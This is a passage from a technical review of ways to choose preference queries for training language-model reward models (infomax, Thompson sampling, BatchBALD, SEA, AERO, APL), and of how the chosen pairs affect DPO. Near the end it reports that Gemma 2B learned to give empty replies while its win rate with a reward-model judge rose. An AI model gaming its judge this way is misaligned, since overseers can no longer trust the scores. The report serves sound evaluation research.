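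The trained models gathered more information and did better at the game, including on categories of items that were not in the training data. The improvement also carried over to Medi-Q, where the model questions a simulated patient. Rewarding expected information worked better than rewarding the information each answer actually provided, and counting several steps helped where greedy selection falls short.

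These questions are open-ended, so the model can write one that sets up the next. A learner limited to choosing pairs from a pool has fewer chances to do this. The calculated information also depends on the larger model's estimates of how people would answer.

### Batches that ask the same thing

Labelling projects often send out many queries at once, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next would take too long. Choosing the queries with the highest individual scores can then waste most of the batch. Suppose 32 prompts each have one reply in Spanish and one in Portuguese, and the learner doesn't know which language the rater reads. Each comparison has an expected information of almost one bit, so the scores add up to about 32 bits, but the first answer makes the other 31 redundant.

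The batch needs a joint score, the information that all its answers provide together:

$$I(r;\, y_1, \dots, y_B) = H(y_1, \dots, y_B) - \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y_i \mid r)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the whole set of answers. It is low when the answers are likely to agree, as with the 32 language questions. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal introduced this joint score in 2019 as BatchBALD. In the five-response example, asking about C and D twice has a joint score of 0.98 bits, while asking about C and D once and about E and A once has a joint score of 1.71 bits.

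A learner can build the batch greedily, adding whichever query raises the joint score most. With independent noise, the 63% guarantee applies to the resulting batch. The button problem can still arise if the learner wants information only about the favourite. A batch containing the button test and the four feature questions would identify the favourite, but neither kind of question raises the joint score when added first.

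The joint score is also much harder to calculate. A batch of ten comparisons has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a batch of 32 has over four billion, so the learner has to estimate the entropy from samples.

A small ensemble also limits the score, because ten reward models can represent at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of uncertainty, however many queries the batch contains. Once the first few queries have distinguished the ten models, every remaining query appears to add almost no information, and the score can't rank them. An ensemble of 100 raises the limit only to 6.6 bits.

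### Spreading a batch over different prompts

The learner can instead require variety directly. Dwaracherla and colleagues took one pair from each of 32 prompts, which prevents a batch from filling with near-copies of one pair. This rule doesn't help with the language questions, because they come from different prompts.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues found that choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone led to redundant queries. To maximise the entropy of the chosen prompts as a group, their method, BAL-PM, adds to the score a second term that rewards prompts unlike those already chosen. It measures likeness by the distance between the language model's embeddings of the prompts, so a prompt in a sparsely covered region scores higher.

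On two datasets of human preferences, BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection. Part of this saving may come from the variety of prompts rather than from better estimates of uncertainty, since the diversity term doesn't use the reward models.

Variety of prompts is only a proxy for variety of information. Prompts about cooking and tax law may be far apart in the embedding space, but if the rater chooses between a Spanish and a Portuguese reply to each, both answers show the same language preference. BAL-PM would also tend to pick only one of two similar prompts, even though their reply pairs might test quite different preferences.

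## Tests in which a reward model learns as answers arrive

The guarantees above seldom cover a working language model, so the evidence for choosing one rule over another comes mainly from experiments. In a direct comparison from 2024, double Thompson sampling beat infomax, Boltzmann selection and passive sampling. In 2026, much of the same team used infomax in a system that needed less than a tenth as many answers as standard training. The 2026 study didn't compare infomax with Thompson sampling or Boltzmann selection, so it doesn't overturn the 2024 result.

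### The 2024 comparison

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave each rule the same task. For every prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses, and the rule picked two to show a simulated rater. The prompts came from a dataset of requests for help that Anthropic released. The reward model learned from the rater's answers after every batch of 32 prompts, but Gemini Nano never changed. Infomax (in the form of the variance rule) and double Thompson sampling used the ten-member ensemble described earlier.

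The rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model, and trained on human comparisons. The researchers wanted a rater more complex than the learner because people's preferences may be more complex than anything the learner can represent. The rater's scores agreed with people's choices in about 75% of held-out comparisons. During the experiment, it sampled its answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

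To test a reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the chosen response to an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling performed best. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind it. Boltzmann selection was the best of the rules that use a single reward model, but double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin too. Passive sampling took 30,000 queries to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. If each comparison took a person five minutes, double Thompson sampling would save about 2,250 hours of work.

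The reduction in queries grew with the win rate, and the researchers suggest that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, though they say their plots are not conclusive. All the win rates appeared to be levelling off. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a huge difference in the number of queries, so the ratio of queries can grow even if the gap in quality does not.

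The size of the saving may also depend on the limit on stored answers, because the learner trained only on its latest 3,200. By query 30,000, passive sampling had dropped its first 26,800 answers, though the network's weights still reflected them to some extent. Double Thompson sampling reached the same win rate at around 3,000 queries, before it had to drop any. Every rule had the same limit, but it may have hurt the slower ones more.

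### Why infomax fell behind

The researchers blame the weakness discussed earlier, that infomax selects questions whose answers don't help find good responses. This would explain why infomax did well at first. A new reward model has learned almost nothing, so nearly any informative answer helps it distinguish good responses from bad. Later, the errors that matter are mostly among the best few of the 100 responses, but infomax may still be selecting pairs like C and D.

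The test also suited double Thompson sampling, because it depended only on which response had the highest score. Infomax might have done better in a test of how well each reward model predicts preferences between random pairs, but the researchers don't report results from such a test for each rule.

Other parts of the design may have limited infomax's performance, including the small ensemble used to estimate variance. The researchers also tried 1, 10 and 100 training steps after each batch. Infomax improved with more steps, while the other rules eventually overfitted, so infomax might have improved further with more than 100 steps.

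Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledge two broader limits. The language model, Gemini Nano, was fixed, so the finished system could only choose among responses that Gemini Nano already wrote. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings. Making a single network up to 16 times wider did not substantially improve results, which suggests that the embeddings limited performance. The researchers expected better results from also training more of the language model.

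### A language model that learns too

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which shares three of the 2024 study's four authors, removes both limits. Asghari and colleagues used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. After each batch of 64 answers, the online versions of their system updated the reward model, including the part that produces the embeddings, and then the language model.

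The reward model guides the language model's training. It takes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates the probability $p$ that the rater would prefer $y$. Training then changes the probability of writing $y$ in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without $\epsilon$, training makes a response more likely if it would probably win and less likely if it would probably lose. Adding $\epsilon$, a small positive number called an affirmative nudge, makes every response slightly more likely than it would otherwise be. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate could delay the collapse but reduced performance, whereas the nudge prevented the collapse without reducing performance. A further penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its recent versions.

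They compared four versions of the system:

| Version | When the language model changes | Pair that the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the answers are in | Two random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 answers, with training restarted each time | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 answers | A random pair from 16 responses by the current model |
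| Online with infomax | After every 64 answers | The highest-variance pair from 16 responses by the current model |

The rater was again simulated, this time by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers measured how often this rater preferred each trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The online version with infomax needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the offline version with 200,000.

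### How much came from choosing queries

This tenfold saving comes from comparing the first and last rows of the table, so it combines the benefits of updating the language model online and choosing better queries. Comparing the last two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of query choice. Both versions update after every batch and draw 16 responses, but one picks a pair at random and the other uses the variance rule.

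The variance rule did better. Asghari and colleagues call the gains from online updating and from query choice enormous. They plot results for all four versions but give a multiple only for the two gains together, so it would be wrong to credit infomax with the whole tenfold saving.

The online version also computes the reward from the embedding with a single linear layer, while the infomax version uses a small neural network. The researchers say that this network didn't improve the other versions, so it probably explains little of the difference in results.

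None of the four versions uses Thompson sampling or Boltzmann selection. The study is evidence that the variance rule beats random choice in this system, but not that it beats the rule that won in 2024.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million answers would match offline training with one billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method:

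$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly it approaches 100%. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline answers that would match $n$ online ones:

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{online}}}\right)^{b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

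If 20,000 online answers match 200,000 offline ones and a million match a billion, the ratio of the exponents is about 2.2. Each time the online answers double, matching them takes about 4.5 times as many offline answers, so the projected saving keeps growing. The projection is sensitive to the fit. With a ratio of 1.8 and the same starting point, the saving at a million online answers would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

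A billion offline answers is 5,000 times as many as the study could have collected with one answer for each of its 200,000 training prompts. The curve also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levels off earlier, it may never match the online method, however many answers it uses. If the online method levels off first, the saving could stop growing well before it reaches a thousandfold.

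### Why use the rule that lost?

The two studies are compatible. Double Thompson sampling beat the variance rule in 2024, and the variance rule beat random choice in 2026. Double Thompson sampling might have done better still in 2026. It is odd that the researchers went back to the rule that had lost, and Asghari and colleagues don't explain why. The studies' designs suggest possible reasons, but these are inferences.

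One possible explanation is that a language model that improves during training may stop writing poor responses, which would leave infomax with fewer useless questions to ask. If the model in the five-response example no longer produced C and D, infomax would start by comparing E with A or B, as double Thompson sampling does five times out of six. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report how the quality of the 16 responses changed.

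Another possible reason is that poor responses matter more when the reward model trains a language model. In 2024, the final system used the reward model only to pick the best response. In 2026, the language model learned from comparisons between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and sometimes between the second-highest and second-lowest. If the reward model misorders C and D, it may train the language model on the wrong response.

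The variance estimates were probably better too. With 100 networks instead of ten, and 120 pairs to choose from instead of 4,950, a pair was less likely to be chosen just because its variance estimate was too high by chance.

### Infomax against Thompson sampling with an improving model

The closest test of the first explanation comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, updating it online with DPO. For each post, the current model wrote 20 summaries. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated uncertainty, and a larger reward model acted as the rater. The researchers ran each experiment three times, with a limit of 50,000 queries.

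They compared three ways to choose a pair:

- The uncertainty rule picks the pair whose reward difference varies most across the ensemble. It is close to the variance rule but uses rewards instead of preference probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling works as before.
- A hybrid rule picks one summary by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the summary that gives the most variable preference probability.

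In the five-response example, the hybrid always compares E with A or B. If Thompson sampling picks E, the most uncertain opponent is A or B, and if it picks A or B, the most uncertain opponent is E. The hybrid therefore avoids comparing C with D, as well as the less informative comparison of A with B.

The ranking depended on what the researchers measured. During training, the rater saw the best summaries under double Thompson sampling and the worst under the uncertainty rule. But when the researchers tested the language model on new posts, the hybrid did best, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling.

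With a reward model that learned as answers arrived, a form of infomax beat double Thompson sampling, the opposite of the 2024 result. This makes the choice of the variance rule in 2026 look more reasonable. The result doesn't establish that the model's learning caused the change, because the researchers didn't repeat the three-way comparison with a fixed model.

They offer another explanation. Double Thompson sampling tends to show two similarly good summaries, which produce smaller DPO updates, so the language model learns less from each answer. The uncertainty rule may have won partly because its pairs were better training examples for the language model, regardless of how much they improved the reward model. This explanation applies less directly to the 2026 system, where the language model learns from the reward model's estimates instead of directly from the rater's choices.

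The rater in this test always chose the summary with the higher score. With such a rater, comparing A with B would yield a full bit instead of 0.16 bits, as much as comparing C with D. Double Thompson sampling often shows close pairs, so the lack of noise should have helped it, but it still came last on the final test.

Liu and colleagues built the hybrid into a complete system called SEA. To reach the same win rates, it needed a fifth to a half as many queries as an online system that shows random pairs. This was partly because, after the first 1,000 examples, the ensemble replaced the rater for about 30% of the preference labels used to train the language model.

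The researchers also tested a version with a fixed language model, following the 2024 design. This version used its reward model to choose the best of several responses, but it stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Versions that also trained the language model improved more, which supports the view that the fixed model limited the results of Dwaracherla and colleagues.

The three-way comparison used only the smallest language model, so its results may not hold for larger ones. In the same study, APL, an earlier method for actively choosing queries, clearly beat random pairs on a model with one billion parameters but did almost the same as random pairs on one with 6.9 billion.

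### Eight rules on the last layer

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight scoring methods on two datasets, using three language models of two to eight billion parameters. The methods included predictive entropy, BatchBALD and picking the pair with the largest estimated reward gap. Two classical experimental designs, applied to the last layer of the reward model, performed best and were stable across models and datasets.

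The researchers recommend D-optimal design, which is closely related to expected information gain and was covered in the section on ensembles. The study is therefore evidence for a form of infomax, although D-optimal design needs only one reward model instead of an ensemble.

Selecting the pair with the largest reward gap is the opposite of selecting by predictive entropy. In the five-response example, it would compare A or B with C or D, which yields only 0.05 bits. Some researchers use it because it includes responses that seem good, but the model seldom learns anything new from the rater's answer.

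Finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an impractical number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead imagine asking about every pair in the pool, then calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted slightly less. Apart from a factor that is the same for every pair, the score is

$$w\,d^\top H_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\,d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the pair's embeddings, $w = p(1-p)$, and $H_{\text{pool}}$ is the Fisher information from the whole pool. The learner asks about the pairs with the highest scores.

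This shortcut lowers a pair's score when other pairs test the same thing. If 32 pairs test whether the rater reads Spanish or Portuguese, and no others in the pool do, each gets 1/32 of the score of a pair that tests something unique. This keeps language questions from filling the batch, but it may leave them out altogether, even though the answer would help with 32 prompts.

Labels in the study were also more useful when the learner could compare responses to different prompts. These comparisons are harder for people to make. It's easy to say which of two summaries of an article is better, but much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a correct tax calculation.

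### Deciding which prompts need a rater

All the studies above either ask a question about each prompt they select or choose from a pool of pairs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also selects which prompts to send to the rater. For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward models votes for the response it rates highest. The prompt's score is the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all the reward models agree. For the five responses, with half the votes for E and a quarter each for A and B, the score is 1.5 bits, the same as the uncertainty about which response is best.

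The system splits each batch into high-scoring and low-scoring prompts. For each high-scoring prompt, it chooses a pair with a hybrid rule like SEA's and sends it to the rater. For each low-scoring prompt, the ensemble labels the pair whose preference it predicts most confidently. The system also discards pairs whose average choice noise is too high, which usually means that the individual reward models predict probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.71.

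The test compared AERO with SEA and with online DPO, which shows the rater random pairs. The table gives the final win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by another language model and adjusted for response length. The number of queries to the rater is in brackets.

| Language model | Before training | Random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
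| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer queries than SEA. It clearly did better only with Qwen, and the two Llama results are too close to tell which method was better. The results for the largest model come from a single run. The study didn't include pure infomax or double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which of those is better.

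Choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every query budget than choosing the same share of prompts at random. AERO may still have used more queries than it needed. In a single run, sending the rater only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement gave a win rate of 66.2% over the initial model after 10,400 queries. AERO's automatic threshold gave about 64% after roughly 27,000.

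The ensemble's own labels were less reliable than its agreement might suggest. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of them against the rater and found that 76.4% matched, even though the ensemble was confident about these pairs and its members largely agreed on the prompts.

AERO needed fewer labels but more computation. It generated ten times as many responses as online DPO, and three runs with the smaller Llama model took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67. The extra computation is worthwhile if people provide the answers, but less so if a cheap language model does.

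### What a simulated rater can hide

The 2024 and 2026 Google studies, SEA and AERO, used a reward model as the rater in place of a person, and usually used it to judge the finished system too. If the rater has an odd preference, such as for a particular phrase, a learner that discovers it gets a higher win rate. A selection rule that learns the rater's preferences quickly will also learn these odd ones quickly.

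Singhal and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the judge matters. They tested their largest Llama models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After an adjustment for style, the untrained model scored 17.0, online DPO 17.7, AERO 17.2 and SEA 15.8. The margins of error were one to two points, so none of the methods clearly improved on the untrained model. On AlpacaEval, which used a different judge, AERO and SEA had raised the same model's win rate from 29.7% to 44.4%.

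The choice of rater used in training can also change how the methods rank. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model they used as a rater with GPT-4o mini, whose answers can vary, SEA still came first. APL had beaten random pairs with the same size of language model, but with the new rater it learned quickly at first and ended up behind random pairs. XPO, which encourages exploration through the training objective, had given only a small improvement at that size but now finished clearly ahead of random pairs.

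Simulated raters often have simpler noise than people do. Some simulated raters always choose the response with the higher score, so their choices have no noise. Both Google studies drew answers from the Bradley-Terry model, which their learners also assumed. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare their rater to a pool of people who disagree, but the rater's answers all come from one fixed reward function, so it can't reproduce groups with opposite preferences.

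The Google raters may also have been unusually easy to learn from. Gemini Pro probably had more in common with Gemini Nano than a person would, so its preferences may have been easier to represent with Nano's embeddings. The researchers made the rater larger than the learner to reduce this problem, but a larger model can still miss the same things as a smaller one.

A direct test with people would be expensive but possible. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to match 30,000 passive ones. At five minutes per comparison, 3,000 queries would take 250 hours for each rule.

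## Tests in which the pairs train another model

When other people will train their own models on the answers, a good query must also be a good training example. In a 2026 comparison of nine ways to choose pairs, infomax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse datasets for DPO than random choice. The best datasets paired a good response with a much worse one.

### Nine ways to build a dataset

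Melikidze and colleagues started from about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one response to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks guided the choice of pairs and learned from the answers after every batch of 64 prompts.

The rater was a large language model, Qwen 3 235B. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. Its answers contained no random noise, so even a near-tie got a definite winner.

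The researchers then used each dataset to train two new models. One was a language model with eight billion parameters, trained with DPO and tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The other was a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2.

Infomax here means picking the pair with the widest interval around its preference probability. Four of the other rules look for a large gap in quality:

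- Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a score for every response and takes the best, then draws again and takes the worst.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively if the estimates erred in its favour.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model wins. It needs no rater.

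In the five-response example, double reversed Thompson sampling that draws whole reward functions would always compare A, B or E with C or D. Its expected information gain would average 0.34 bits, less than the 0.41 bits from a random pair. DeltaUCB would compare E with C or D.

The table shows the judge's average score for the responses in each dataset and how much each dataset improved the new models. Before training, the language model averaged 0.506 on its four tests and the reward model scored 0.290.

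| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
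| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, but it compared them with others that were almost as good. Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the large recent models nearly always scored well, so the ensemble's uncertainty about them was low, while the small ones were erratic. C and D illustrate the same weakness, except that they are far apart in quality, whereas the pairs infomax chose were closer in quality than random pairs. The ensemble's uncertainty was often high for pairs that the judge rated similarly.

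The average gain after DPO mostly reflects AlpacaEval 2, where scores rose far more than on the other benchmarks. Without it, the average gains are 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling, 0.036 for random pairs, 0.019 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for infomax, so the ranking of the methods stays the same.

### Why a predictable answer can still teach

DPO treats the language model itself as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response $y$ is

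$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two together. When the rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, one training step moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)$$

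The bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards currently assign to the rejected response being the better one. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and this factor is 0.5 for every pair.

This is why A against D can be a good training example even though the ensemble already gives A a 96% chance of winning. The model in training starts at 50% for every pair, so this comparison affects it as much as one whose outcome the ensemble could not predict.

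The size of the quality gap affects what the model learns from the bracket. If two responses are almost equally good, their differences may be incidental, such as a turn of phrase, and training will reinforce whichever one the winner had. Melikidze and colleagues also argue that large gaps give a less noisy signal. With a Bradley-Terry rater, the worse of A and B wins 27% of the time. Each of those wrong answers cancels a correct one in training, leaving a net 46% of answers that push the model the right way, compared with about 92% when the rater compares A or B with C or D. Their judge didn't answer at random, but it could still be wrong about close pairs.

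A larger gap isn't always better, though. MaxMin had the widest gap and the best preferred responses, but DeltaQwen's dataset, whose gap was half the size, worked better for DPO.

DeltaQwen had the highest score after DPO without using any answers from the judge, so it may be unnecessary to pay someone for an answer the collector can predict. For everyday prompts, knowing which model is better may be enough. But this works only where somebody already trusts one model's answers over another's, which may not be true in a specialist field or a language with little training data.

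### What a reward model needs from the same data

DeltaQwen did very badly on RewardBench 2, where random pairs gained nearly three times as much. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to DeltaQwen's lack of variety. A reward model trained only on responses from the same two Qwen models may learn to tell their styles apart, which doesn't help it judge responses from other sources.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, argue that a dataset for reward modelling should cover varied responses and compare pairs with moderate differences in reward. A one-feature example shows why moderate differences help. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times one feature, such as the number of sources cited, and the true weight is 1. A comparison with a reward gap of $g$ carries Fisher information $p(1-p)g^2$ about the weight, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins.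 The information is only about 0.02 for a gap of 0.3, because the answer is nearly a coin toss, and for a gap of 8, because the answer is nearly certain. The information peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

The results on RewardBench 2 fit only part of this argument. Double Thompson sampling, which chose pairs with small gaps, did worse than random pairs, but MaxMin and DeltaUCB, which chose pairs with very large gaps, did better than random. This may be partly because the judge answers without random noise.

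Infomax looks better on this test than after DPO, as we'd expect of a rule designed to learn a reward function. But its lead over random pairs was 0.019, just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. When they repeated the experiment with three other sets of prompts, infomax led by 0.021 and 0.031 on two and trailed by 0.054 on the third, so over all four sets it was practically level with random choice. After DPO, it was behind random pairs every time.

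### How far the quality-gap result extends

The advantage of large gaps for DPO held on all four sets of prompts. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from double reversed Thompson sampling or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs.

The advantage for reward models is less certain. The researchers tuned each active rule by picking the best of 12 combinations of settings on the same benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate the rule's scores. Random selection had no such settings to tune. When they repeated double reversed Thompson sampling with five random seeds, the average gain after DPO was 0.114, still far ahead of random pairs. On RewardBench 2, the average gain was 0.277, within 0.001 of the gain from random pairs.

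They also tuned the settings separately for the two uses. The +0.127 and +0.312 in the table therefore come from two differently tuned versions of the rule, and a single dataset used for both purposes may not produce both results.

The gain also depends on the training method. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of pairs. The table gives the average gain on the four language model tests.

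| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |

The lead of double reversed Thompson sampling over random pairs fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is about as large as the variation in SimPO's results between seeds. The method's remaining advantage is that it learns faster, since random pairs caught up only with large datasets. With IPO, double Thompson sampling did as well as random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that minimising regret or uncertainty is the wrong goal for collecting preference data. The evidence against infomax is consistent, and its IPO model solved almost none of the mathematics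 problems, down from 76% before training. Whether the conclusion holds for double Thompson sampling depends on the training method.

The rule also needs a pool of models that produces both good and bad responses. In a separate test, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling after DPO was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.073 with the 15 smallest and only 0.017 with the 15 largest, because the large models seldom produced a bad response to pair with a good one. Systems in which a single model writes all the candidates may have the same problem.

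### When random pairs are hard to beat

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested such systems. They trained four language models with online DPO, so that the model in training wrote the candidates and then learned from the judge's answers. They compared random pairs with a version of APL, the method that had mixed results against random pairs in the tests of SEA. It works in two stages:

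1. Rank the prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, estimated as the average negative log-probability of the responses it sampled, and keep the highest.
2. From these prompts, take the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implicit reward.

Neither stage measures information gain. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, even if the learner can already predict the rater's preferences well. The entropy estimate also tends to rise with response length. The second stage picks the pairs for which the model already predicts the preference most confidently.

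The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the model before online training, according to the judge named in the row. The change in ability is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks.

| Model, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
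| Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Random pairs had a higher win rate than APL in all six comparisons with a GPT-5 model as judge. With other judges, APL did better in some comparisons and random pairs did better in others.

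In the last row, APL seemed to prevent the large losses of general ability that Gemma 2B sometimes had with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL might make training more stable in fragile cases. But a loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs is about what we'd see if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. Across all 27 combinations of model, task and judge, the average loss exceeded nine points in six with random pairs and in three with APL. On general instructions with one weak judge, Llama lost nine points with APL and gained one with random pairs. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference.

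The collapses also show that a win rate can be worthless on its own. In one example, Gemma 2B learned to give shorter and shorter replies until all 16 sampled replies were empty, while its win rate with the Beaver reward model rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues think that active selection adds little because modern language models already know so much and because the models' own responses are already informative to train on. They may be right, but they tested only one selection rule, on models with at most seven billion parameters, and they acknowledge that rules based on diversity might behave differently. Their title is therefore broader than their evidence, which doesn't cover infomax.

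### Two kinds of reward gap

APL and double reversed Thompson sampling both favour pairs with large reward gaps, but APL struggled to beat random pairs, while double reversed Thompson sampling beat them easily. The most likely reason is that the two methods take their rewards from different sources, though neither study tested this.

Double reversed Thompson sampling uses an ensemble that is separate from the model in training. The ensemble may give A a near-certain win over D before the language model has begun to favour A, so the training step still has its initial weight of 0.5. APL uses the language model's own implicit rewards. These are all zero before training, so they can't yet distinguish between pairs. Later, a large gap means that the model has already learned to favour one response. An implicit gap of 3 reduces the weight of the training step from 0.5 to 0.05 if the judge agrees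 with the model and raises it to 0.95 if the judge disagrees, so APL's choices are valuable mainly when the model is wrong.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, explain APL's results in their own experiments in much the same way. APL did well in the first round with Llama 2, when the implicit rewards were often wrong, but fell behind random selection as the rewards improved.

### Choosing by the model's own gradients

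Lin and colleagues propose a rule that uses the model in training but doesn't look for pairs it is sure about. For each pair, they calculate

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla \hat r(a) - \nabla \hat r(b)$$

The gradient difference $g$ measures how a small change in each model weight would change the implicit reward gap. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $g g^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. A pair therefore scores highly if learning from it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. If rewards were linear in an embedding, the rule would be the simplified D-optimal design that leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it is related to infomax.

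The score doesn't depend on the rater's answers, so the learner can update $V$ after it picks each comparison in a batch. Once it has picked one between a Spanish reply and a Portuguese one, similar comparisons should score lower.

Each round went as follows:

1. The current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs.
2. The program calculated gradients for a small set of added weights, compressed them to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and scaled each to the same length.
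3. The rule picked 50 pairs, and a reward model labelled them.
4. The model trained on the labelled pairs with DPO.

The scaling in step 2 stops a response's length from affecting its score. It improved results on long answers to questions and made little difference on summaries. (The paper contradicts itself about whether unscaled gradients favour short or long responses.)

Lin and colleagues tested three models with two to seven billion parameters on Reddit summaries and long-form questions. They compared their rule with random pairs, APL and APO, which assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. They report that their rule gave higher average rewards than the others throughout, but they plot the results without giving numbers, so the size of the gain is unclear. In at least one case the rules had converged by the last round, and they say larger models tend to show smaller differences.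 The test favoured their rule because APO kept its original responses while the other methods wrote new ones each round, and because the reward model that labelled the pairs also judged the results.

A further experiment supports using the model being trained to choose the pairs. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on the same three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A published dataset has to work for models its collectors have never seen, so a selection rule tailored to one model may be less suitable for building one.

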